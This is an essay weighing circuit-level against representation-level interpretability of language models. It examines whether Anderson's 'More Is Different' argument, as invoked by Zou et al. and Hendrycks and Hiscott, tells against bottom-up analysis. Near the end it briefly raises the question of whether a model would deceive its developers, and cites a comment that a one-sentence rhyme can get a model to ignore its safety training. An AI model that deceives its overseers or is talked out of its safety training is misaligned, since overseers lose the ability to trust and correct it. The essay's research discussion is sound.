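# Does the failure to rebuild a whole from its parts count against bottom-up interpretability?

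## What do circuit-level and representation-level analysis each look at inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The field exists because developers don't specify how a language model performs tasks. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and the resulting model can translate, write code or name the capital of Texas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

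Circuit-level (or bottom-up) analysis starts with small components of the network and traces how they combine. Representation-level (or top-down) analysis starts with a concept people already have, such as honesty, and looks for the corresponding pattern of activity across many neurons.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Its smallest working unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while the activations change with the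 text.

Most large language models today are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form suited to analyzing its parts. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then processes these lists (GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 96 layers), and a last step converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. The attention part contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP part is a set of neurons that processes each position separately.

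No layer overwrites the list of numbers it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list at any depth is a running total:

activation vector after layer *L* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *L*

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. The list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one position in the text is an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which is still few for the amount of information it carries. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 neurons for each entry.

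The individual entries of this vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and making matching adjustments to every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. People who study the residual stream therefore look mostly at directions in it, which are fixed combinations of many entries, rather than at single entries.

### Features and superposition

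A feature is a direction that researchers interpret as representing one property of the input or of the model's state. The simplest kind of direction is a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, gives the example of a curve detector, a neuron that fires when a curved edge of a certain radius and orientation appears in the picture. The best-known example from language involves whole vectors. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector at or near the embedding of "queen", which suggests that one direction tracks gender.

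The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three candidates. The first, any function of the input, seems too broad because it includes "cat plus car" as readily as "cat". The second, any property that people can understand, excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model might have found before any chemist did. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the units of a representation that can't be split into simpler independent factors.

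Interpretability would be much easier if every feature had its own neuron. Some do, but other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons seem to be the norm in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and bits of programming code, depending on context. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a network neuron by neuron, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that cannot be considered individually.

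The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in many features. For example, InceptionV1 has a clean car detector at one layer, but at the next layer the car feature is spread across neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in a very small network. They trained it to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. They varied how often each feature was present.

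- With features present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three.
- With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on and its neighbour is absent, a measurement along the neighbour's direction still gives the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. A ReLU with a slightly negative offset can remove a false signal of that size. But if several features are on at once, the false signals can add up until the features that are present can no longer be separated from those that are absent, so superposition is better suited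 to rare features.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the conditions for superposition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Whether large models work like this is less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and three years later Sharkey and colleagues still treated it as open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

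### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one task in the model. The components may be neurons, attention heads or features. For example, the car detector in InceptionV1 is the output of a small circuit. Strong weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part, so it fires when windows appear above wheels.

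A component that is active at the right moment may only accompany whatever does the job, so researchers intervene to test its role. In ablation, they switch off a component, or replace its output with an average, to see what changes. The short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) mentions researchers who removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by ablating neurons.

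Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run a model on a sentence about Oakland, save the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, and insert it at the same place in a run on the matching sentence about Dallas. One could then see whether the answer changes from a Texan one to a Californian one. Ablation can show that the model relies on a component, but patching gives a better idea of what information the component carries, because the two runs differ in one known respect.

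### One prompt, two analyses

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised an answer to similar sentences during training.

A circuit analyst looks for the chain of components that leads from the words of the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such a chain with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on one prompt. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital. This group and the Texas features together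 promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that does not depend on the intermediate step.

They then tested the diagram on the model itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their original value, a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features largely unaffected, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. Finally, in an experiment similar to patching, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

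This is about as clean as circuit analysis of a large model gets, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it is a selected example. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model.

A representation analyst would start instead with a concept, such as "this text is about Texas". The analyst collects sentences about Houston, El Paso and other Texan places, along with comparable sentences about other states, and records the activation vector that each sentence produces at some layer. The analyst then finds the direction along which the two groups differ, called a reading vector. Next, the analyst runs the Dallas prompt and measures how far the activation vector lies along that direction at each layer and position. To test whether the model's answer depends on the direction,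 the analyst adds or subtracts some of it.

If all goes well, the analyst learns where in the model "Texas" becomes measurable and that changing its representation changes the answer. The analyst does not learn which heads and neurons put it there, or how the model gets from Texas to Austin. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, count this as a strength because they say the approach should study representations on their own terms and leave lower-level details aside. They are also interested in much broader concepts than Texas, including honesty, harmlessness, probability and emotion, for which it is hard to imagine a chain as short as the one from Dallas to Austin.

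Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between identifying the roles of a network's components and identifying the components that fill given roles. A search that starts from given concepts can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Olah and colleagues, for example, had not anticipated a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, apparently to help locate objects against blurred backgrounds. An analyst who starts from components can catalogue many of them and still miss the concept that matters. This happens with sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, no small set of the resulting features matches the concept a practical task calls for.

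Circuit-level and representation-level analysis overlap. Both work with directions in activation space and test their findings by intervening. They differ in where they start and in what they accept as an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues count both approaches as mechanistic interpretability, whereas Bereska and Gavves use that term only for the bottom-up one.

### Access to the parts

Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons at a time. The recordings are noisy, the animal eventually dies, and even a complete map of the connections would not show how strong each one is. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes how much of this difficulty disappears with an artificial network. Anyone who has the weights can record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, look up the exact strength of every connection, and set any neuron to any value. Researchers at different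 institutions can also examine the same neuron. Some companies keep their models' weights private, which limits who can make these measurements but not what can be measured.

Having complete access to a neural network's weights has not been enough to understand it. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network to a large compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. A person who has all the instructions can run the program, copy it and change any line without knowing how it works. Rebuilding a network from all of its parts is trivial, because copying the weights is enough. A more demanding test is to rebuild it from only the parts that somebody has explained and check whether the behaviour returns.

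In 1972 the physicist P. W. Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the parts does not let anyone reconstruct the whole. Zou and colleagues cite his essay in support of starting from representations. If researchers put the explained parts of a network back together and do not recover its behaviour, is that evidence against working from the bottom up, or does it only show that they have not yet explained enough of the parts?

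## What did Anderson claim about rebuilding a whole from its parts?

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, argued against a ranking of the sciences. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which uses known laws to explain phenomena. He classed particle physics as intensive and solid-state physics, Anderson's own field, as extensive. At a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote Weisskopf and conclude that the field had few or no such problems. Anderson thought this reasoning was mistaken about what follows from knowing the laws.

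### Reductionism and the constructionist hypothesis

Anderson fully accepts reductionism, by which he means the view that everything, including living bodies and minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. He thinks nearly all working scientists accept it too. He also doesn't claim that different laws take over at larger scales, as general relativity does in cosmology. Most of what he discusses is ordinary matter, which obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory.

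Anderson rejects the constructionist hypothesis, the view that one could start from the fundamental laws and reconstruct everything else. Reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, does not imply this hypothesis, because everything could obey those laws even if nobody who knew them could do the reconstruction.

The text of Anderson's essay doesn't support its reputation as an attack on reductionism. In *More is Different…Sometimes*, the philosopher Humphreys (2015) argues that Anderson's position is obviously consistent with reductionism and that, contrary to many casual claims, the essay provides no evidence that emergent phenomena exist. Morrison (2006), in *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, recounts a related distinction by Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist and defender of reductionism, between "grand" reductionism, which traces scientific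 principles back to a few universal laws, and "petty" reductionism, the idea that knowing the constituents of a complex system is enough to understand it.

Anderson gives two reasons why reconstruction fails, scale and complexity, though he doesn't separate them very sharply. Scale is a problem because the behavior of many particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behavior of a few. According to Morrison, physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, accurately for isolated atoms and small molecules, but not for more than about ten particles. Beyond that they rely on approximations, which need input from experiments. Some properties also have no exact meaning for a few particles. For example, three or four particles whirling around each other do not form a definite shape. Anderson says that to derive the shape of an atomic nucleus from the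 laws, a physicist would have to solve a problem with infinitely many particles and then apply the answer to a finite nucleus.

The difficulty of complexity is that new properties appear at each level, and people need new concepts to understand them. Anderson roughly orders the sciences so that the objects of each science obey the laws of the one below it. Chemistry comes above many-body physics, for example, and molecular biology above chemistry. But a person who knew only many-body physics would have to come up with the ideas of chemistry, and Anderson thinks this takes just as much creativity as the physics did.

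### Thirty years without an explanation

One of Anderson's examples is superconductivity, in which some materials lose their electrical resistance when they are cold enough. He said physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957, with a theory in which electrons interact through vibrations of the surrounding crystal.

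During those 30 years physicists had the laws they needed but lacked the idea of broken symmetry, which is that a large system can settle into a state with less symmetry than the laws that govern it. In a crystal, for example, the atoms sit at particular points, even though the laws treat all points in space alike. The symmetry that a superconductor breaks is much harder to picture, so it is not surprising that nobody deduced it from the equations.

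The example is good evidence that having the laws is not enough to derive what follows from them. It is weaker evidence that the derivation is impossible, because a theory about electrons did eventually explain superconductivity. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) called this theory the canonical example of an emergent property. He also described broken symmetry as a scheme for getting complex behaviour from simple origins, which sounds somewhat like construction, although someone has to find the organizing idea first.

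Morrison argues that physicists need the detailed theory of the electrons to explain how the symmetry breaks and at what temperature. But exact results such as infinite conductivity follow from the broken symmetry itself, and would still hold if physicists replaced their current theory of the electrons.

### The one-way street

Near the end of the 1972 essay, Anderson writes that there may be no useful parallel between the way complexity appears in simple physical systems and the way it appears in biology or culture, except perhaps that the relationship between a system and its parts is "intellectually a one-way street". He expects synthesis, going from the parts to the whole, to be "all but impossible", but says analysis, going from the whole to the parts, may be "not only possible but fruitful in all kinds of ways".

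He supports the second half of this claim with two cases. One is the Josephson effect, in which the quantum waves of electrons in superconductors interfere on a scale large enough to measure. Anderson says that Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered it without an understanding of the broken symmetry in superconductivity, and that the effect had already made electromagnetic measurements far more accurate. The other is the reduction of genetics to biochemistry and biophysics, which he says gave biology "a whole new aspect".

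Genetics is the clearer example. Biologists knew that organisms inherit traits in certain patterns, asked which molecules were responsible, and learned a great deal from the answer. The Josephson effect is a less clear example, because broken symmetry belongs to a large collection of electrons rather than to any one electron. Still, physicists understood broken symmetry in superconductors only after they had explained superconductivity in terms of electrons.

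Anderson then disagrees with the physicist A. B. Pippard, who had advised scientists to cultivate their own valleys and not build roads over the mountains between the sciences. He replies that such roads are often the quickest shortcut to another part of one's own science. He does complain about molecular biologists who try to reduce everything about human beings, from the common cold to the religious instinct, to "only" chemistry, but his objection is to the word "only". There are more levels of organization between DNA and human behaviour, he says, than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, and each may need its own concepts.

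Nothing in this passage counts against taking a system apart to find out how it works. Zou and colleagues appeal to the essay, but it gives no general reason to expect that analysis into smaller components will fail. Outside physics, the one-way street is also the essay's least well-supported claim. Anderson works through several physical examples in detail, but for biology and the social sciences he only says what he expects.

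### A proof about infinite lattices

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, called Anderson's examples largely speculative and looked for a case in which they could prove that reconstruction fails. They used the Ising lattice, a model that physicists first introduced to describe magnets. It is a grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1, and in two dimensions each spin interacts only with its four neighbours. Every arrangement of the spins has an energy:

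energy = sum over neighbouring pairs of (*c* × spin × spin) + sum over all spins of (*M* × spin)

Here *c* is the strength of the interaction between two neighbours and *M* is the external magnetic field at one spin. The arrangement with the lowest energy is the ground state. Gu and colleagues considered infinite lattices in which one finite block of interactions repeats, so a short description fully specifies how the parts interact.

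Their proof turns such a lattice into a computer. They design blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement performs a logical operation, so that if a magnetic field fixes the inputs along one edge, the opposite edge holds the output. They then tile the plane with these blocks so that each row computes the next. The ground state encodes the complete history of a cellular automaton, a line of cells that all update by the same rule, with each row of blocks representing one time step.

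Some cellular automata can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. So no procedure can answer every question about the ground states of these lattices.

To extend the unanswerable questions to properties that matter to physicists, Gu and colleagues add "magnifier" blocks, each all 0s or all 1s depending on its input. If the magnifiers are big enough, they dominate the lattice's magnetization, which is the proportion of spins in state 1. Knowing the magnetization would then reveal how many of the automaton's cells are "alive" on average over its infinite history, which is undecidable. Similar constructions work for correlations between distant spins and for the number of ground states.

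"Undecidable" means that no single method gives the right answer for every lattice of this kind. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that physicists can still solve many individual lattices, but argue that for each such quantity there must be at least one lattice whose value nobody can prove. Humphreys notes that their argument is not a formal proof and omits details, which makes the treatment of the infinite limit hard to assess. The lattices are highly artificial. In the comments on *Infinity Really is Different* (2008), a physicist's blog post about the result, one reader objected that the complexity lies in the specially chosen interactions. The physicist agreed that the system is far from natural and called the result a proof in principle.

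The more serious limitation is that the lattice has to be infinite. The ground state of a finite lattice can always be found by listing every arrangement and comparing their energies. This quickly becomes impractical, since a lattice of 10 by 10 spins has about 10³⁰ arrangements. A shortcut that always works is also unlikely. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (Gu and Perales, 2012) gives a simple version of an earlier proof that the problem is in general NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. A finite lattice may therefore take too long to solve in practice, even though listing every arrangement would eventually solve it.

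A language model is finite too. It computes each token in a limited number of arithmetic steps, so anyone with the weights can find out how it responds to a prompt by running it. Even questions about all prompts up to a certain length are decidable in principle, because there are finitely many such prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check one by one. That is a good reason to want a shorter explanation, and the undecidability proof does not rule one out.

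Gu and colleagues anticipate the objection about finite systems. They say that even if a supercomputer could simulate a complex system, people would not understand the system without macroscopic concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. This seems right and is close to what Anderson had said, but it is an argument about what understanding requires and does not depend on the proof.

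### When the parts do explain the whole

Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and human problem solving, started from a similar position in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), ten years before Anderson's essay. He thought that somebody could be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice, because it is not trivial to infer the properties of a complex whole from its parts and the laws of their interaction. But he described how this inference becomes much easier when a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that it consists of subsystems with strong interactions inside them and weak interactions between them.

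His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between the rooms insulate well, while the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If all the cubicles are the same size, the temperature *T* of cubicle *i* changes as follows:

rate of change of *Tᵢ* = sum over neighbouring cubicles *j* of *rᵢⱼ* × (*Tⱼ* − *Tᵢ*)

The coefficient *r* is large for two cubicles in the same room and small for two cubicles separated by a room wall. Suppose the building has two rooms, one with cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees and the other with cubicles at 24 and 30. After several hours, one room is at about 15 degrees throughout and the other at about 27. After several days, the whole building is at about 21.

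In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next. Someone who studies the rooms of such a building separately can combine the results with little loss.

Simon admits that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are like this, but he thinks they are common in nature because complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he is interrupted. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times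 as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon also warns that complex systems without such a hierarchy may be largely beyond human understanding, because analyzing them would require tracking too many interactions at once.

Whether a trained neural network is nearly decomposable is an empirical question. Simon's evolutionary argument doesn't settle it, because training adjusts the weights together rather than assembling finished parts one after another. If networks rely heavily on superposition, single neurons are probably a poor choice of subsystem, but there may be better ones. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) recommends looking for a scale between the smallest components and the whole at which new entities appear and interact only weakly. He also advises funders and individual scientists to invest in approaches that span several scales.

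Strong interactions between the parts make an explanation harder to find, but they do not rule it out. In *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, the philosopher William Bechtel (2011) describes how biologists explain mechanisms by first taking them apart into components and their operations (decomposition). They then put the pieces back together, often in a computational model, to find out how the whole behaves (recomposition). For some processes, such as the synthesis of a protein from a gene, a biologist can simply imagine the steps in order. This stops working if later steps affect earlier ones, because the same component, which Bechtel compares to a player in an orchestra, may then behave differently at different times.

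The daily rhythm of living cells is an example. In most organisms, a gene produces a protein that travels back into the cell nucleus and blocks the gene from producing more. Once the cell has broken down the protein, production starts again. Biologists can't tell from a diagram of this loop whether the amount of protein will keep rising and falling or settle at a constant level, because, as Bechtel says, feedback makes oscillation possible but doesn't guarantee it. To find out, they need to know how fast each step runs and calculate the result.

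Recomposition is much less ambitious than the reconstruction that Anderson thought nearly impossible. Biologists already know that cells have a daily rhythm, and they have found the gene and the protein by taking the cell apart. They want to know whether these parts, connected in this way, are enough to produce the rhythm, and they don't have to predict it from the laws of chemistry. A successful model does not make the higher level redundant. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* points out that a mechanism still interacts as a whole with other mechanisms after biologists have discovered the operations inside it.

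If the model does not produce the rhythm, biologists may have divided the cell into the wrong parts or left something out. In Bechtel's view, the assumption that a mechanism decomposes into separate operations, each located in its own part, is a fallible heuristic. He also notes that biologists often work with explanations they know to be incomplete, and that explanations they believed complete sometimes turn out to have gaps.

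## How is Anderson's claim turned into an argument against circuit-level analysis?

Anderson's essay is about physics and predates language models. Zou and colleagues apply it to AI in the introduction to *Representation Engineering*, where they say Anderson "described how complex phenomena cannot simply be explained from the bottom-up". They then cite the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look from the top down as well, and to choose units of analysis at which general rules appear.

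Their summary is slightly stronger than what Anderson claimed. He denied that anyone could *reconstruct* everything from the fundamental laws. *Explaining* something from the bottom up, as physicists eventually did with superconductivity, is easier because the person explaining it already knows what the result should be.

### A paper and an essay

Zou and colleagues give the fuller version of the argument in an appendix. They define emergent phenomena as ones that do not occur in a system's parts, and say that excessive reductionism makes them hard to capture. "Representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability," they write, echoing a line of Anderson's, "just as biology is not applied chemistry."

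The rest of the appendix is more conciliatory. It accepts that somebody could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or a network's representations from the interactions of its neurons, and doubts only that this would be useful. It also calls for research from both the bottom level and the top, with "staircases" (Gell-Mann's image) between them.

The main text of the paper contains the stronger claim that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks "even in principle". This is compatible with the appendix, because representations could depend entirely on neurons without the neurons forming separate circuits for separate tasks. But its support comes from experiments in which networks kept working after researchers removed whole layers, not from Anderson.

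Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the paper's last-listed author, took a harder line two years later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written with Laura Hiscott. The essay never names Anderson but relies on the same idea. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that complex systems consist of huge numbers of components with weak, nonlinear connections, and have properties that a few of the same components would not have. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of every neuron. They think AI researchers should likewise begin with higher-level characteristics.

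The weather example helps critics of circuit-level analysis less than it first appears to. Forecasting models divide the atmosphere into many small cells, rather than tracking molecules, and calculate how each cell affects its neighbours. They still work from the parts to the whole, using parts of a sensible size. The example supports choosing parts carefully more than it supports giving up on analysing parts.

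Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people can't explain many of their own decisions. For example, a driver often has no idea why they picked one parking spot over the next. This shows that introspection is limited, but a circuit analyst measures a model's activations from outside and doesn't rely on the model's introspection.

They put more weight on the field's track record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". Some of the failures they list have little to do with circuits. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. One team found that the maps barely changed when it replaced layers of the model with random values, which is damning for the method. The list also includes feature visualization, which produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. But Zou and colleagues, Hendrycks included, had treated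 both methods as separate from mechanistic interpretability.

A 2021 study of the language model BERT is more relevant. It found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished in a different dataset. This is a good reason to distrust labels on single neurons, though circuit analysts already had another reason, superposition. The two most relevant items are a circuit study of DeepMind's large model Chinchilla and DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The essay does not discuss the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues had published two months earlier.

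Hendrycks and Hiscott want less money and talent to go into mechanistic interpretability, though they do not call for an end to it. They also want people who plan for AI safety to assume that it will not succeed. In 2023, Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted research on both approaches. The case for the change rests mostly on the track record, since the 2023 paper already contained the argument about complex systems.

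### The argument in premises

Neither text sets out its argument formally. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. A large language model is a complex system, whose behaviour comes from the interactions of a huge number of components.
2. Complex systems have emergent properties, which their parts lack and which people need separate concepts to understand.
3. Knowing the parts of a complex system does not enable anyone to reconstruct its emergent properties.
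4. The properties of language models that matter most for safety, such as honesty, are emergent.
5. Circuit-level analysis tries to explain a model by working from its parts to the whole.
6. Therefore, circuit-level analysis will not explain the properties that matter most for safety, and researchers should start from representations.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of many complex systems, but it conflates a whole having properties that its parts lack with the parts being insufficient to explain it. A whole often has such properties without being hard to explain. InceptionV1's car detector responds to cars, while the window and wheel detectors that feed into it do not. Car detection is therefore emergent by the definition in the appendix of Zou and colleagues, yet a single sentence about windows above wheels explains most of it. To get from emergence to a limit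 on circuits, the critics need the stronger claim, which no definition can establish, that the parts leave out something essential.

Premise 4 is plausible but untested. Honesty might depend on thousands of small effects throughout a model, or it might depend mostly on a modest number of components. Nobody can tell which by reasoning about complex systems in general.

Premise 5 describes only half of what circuit analysts do. In a table, Zou and colleagues associate bottom-up research with composition and top-down research with decomposition, which they describe as breaking a large problem into smaller ones. By that standard, Lindsey and colleagues' analysis of the Dallas prompt was partly top-down, because they started with the model naming the right capital and worked out which features contributed to that answer. Anderson expected working from the whole to the parts to be fruitful.

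### Three senses of reconstruction

The third premise carries most of the argument, and whether it is true depends on what "reconstruct" means.

Anderson's claim is about deriving the whole from the general laws its parts obey. In a transformer, these laws would be the rules that every model of that design follows, such as how a neuron adds up its inputs or how an attention head moves information between positions. No one can derive from these rules that a model will answer "Austin", because a model with random weights follows the same rules and produces gibberish. So Anderson's claim is true of neural networks, more obviously than it is of matter. But it does not count against circuit analysts, because they do not attempt this derivation. They study a particular trained model and can look up all its weights.

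In a second sense, reconstruction means specifying every part and running the result on a computer. Every network can be reconstructed in this sense, because anyone who copies the weights and runs the model has done so. Scale, one of Anderson's two reasons for pessimism, is therefore a much weaker reason for neural networks. Companies run networks with a trillion weights all day, even though doing so is expensive.

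Circuit analysts and their critics disagree about reconstruction in a third sense, the reassembly test, in which researchers put only the explained parts back together and check whether the behaviour returns. Suppose a researcher has explained 30 of a model's 500 attention heads as a circuit for naming capitals. She replaces the outputs of the other 470 heads with their averages and gives the model 100 prompts about capitals. If the full model answers 95 correctly and the reduced model answers 93, the 30 heads are probably enough for this task. If the reduced model answers only 40 correctly, the circuit is missing something the task needs.

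The researcher could not tell from a bad score what went wrong. Perhaps ten more heads contribute and a second attempt will find them. The averages might also have put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which would make the circuit look worse than it is. Or the task might depend on small contributions from nearly all the heads, in which case there would be no small circuit to find. The critics predict this last outcome, and they could be right about some behaviours but not others.

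Premise 3 is therefore true if it is about general laws, false if it is about running all the parts, and an open empirical question if it is about the explained parts alone. The conclusion needs the premise to be true in the third sense. Anderson's essay doesn't establish that, because he did not consider systems in which someone can read every part, keep some and switch off the rest. Critics who want to show that circuits are a dead end need evidence from reassembly tests on real models. A single failure would be weak evidence, while repeated failures by competent researchers on many tasks would be much stronger.

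A critic could reply that a successful reassembly might still leave people confused. A circuit with 10,000 accurately labelled features could reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, and a person could read every label without understanding what the model is doing. This is Anderson's other reason for pessimism, that each level needs new concepts, and it applies to neural networks too. It is a good argument for also looking for higher-level concepts, but it doesn't show that the labels are useless or that the concepts will come from people who ignore the parts. Physicists needed both a higher-level concept and a theory of the parts to explain superconductivity.

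This leaves the more modest claim that representations are worth studying at their own level, whether or not anyone can derive them from neurons. Zou and colleagues make this claim in their appendix. It seems right, but it gives no reason to do less circuit-level analysis.

### Arguments that do not need Anderson

The critics have several other arguments, which would stand even if Anderson had never written his essay.

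One argument is about size. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that interpretability researchers want a highly detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to work with. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph describing the model would have to compress it by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

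This is a convincing argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it has much less force against a short explanation of one thing the model does. "The model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, with some help from a shortcut" fits into a paragraph. It omits nearly everything in the weights, including whatever the model has learned about chemistry, French and the other 49 state capitals, because none of that is needed to explain this answer. Likewise, somebody can explain why a network detected a pedestrian in one picture without giving a rule that works for all pictures. A billion such explanations might fill a terabyte, but nobody would have to read them all to understand one of them.

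This reply is limited because some of the most important safety questions concern all of a model's behaviour, such as whether it would ever deceive its developers. Explaining many individual answers does not settle such a question. That would take a general account of how the model handles deception, and nobody knows how short such an account could be.

In a related argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that much of a model's complexity deals with cases for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Compressing the model into an explanation based on a few core features will tend to leave these cases out, and dangerous behaviour often occurs in them. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that looking for explanations can lead learners to overlook exceptions.

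The worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A measurement along a reading vector reduces an activation vector with thousands of entries to a single number. The forum post *Interpretability through two lenses* drew a similar objection. It advocates a search for simple laws of language models, like the laws of thermodynamics, which describe the countless molecules of a gas with a few variables such as pressure and temperature. A commenter replied that alignment failures are more likely to be narrow exploits and odd corner cases than one quantity that drifts past a threshold. On this view, if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a method that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event that people need to prevent, so edge cases are a reason for more detail. The author answered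 that the details of features and circuits are useful too, and that he only wanted more recognition for the alternative.

Zou and colleagues also raise an objection about control. They say that changes to the underlying mechanisms of a complex system often have diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of it, and that safety engineers therefore commonly work from the top down. This is plausible, since fixing one software bug can cause others. But control is a separate matter from explanation, since a doctor can understand a disease without being able to cure it. It also isn't obvious that top-down control avoids the problem. When a researcher adds a direction to the activation vector at one layer, every later layer processes the altered vector, and side effects can arise there as well. Researchers would have to measure how large the side effects are in each case.

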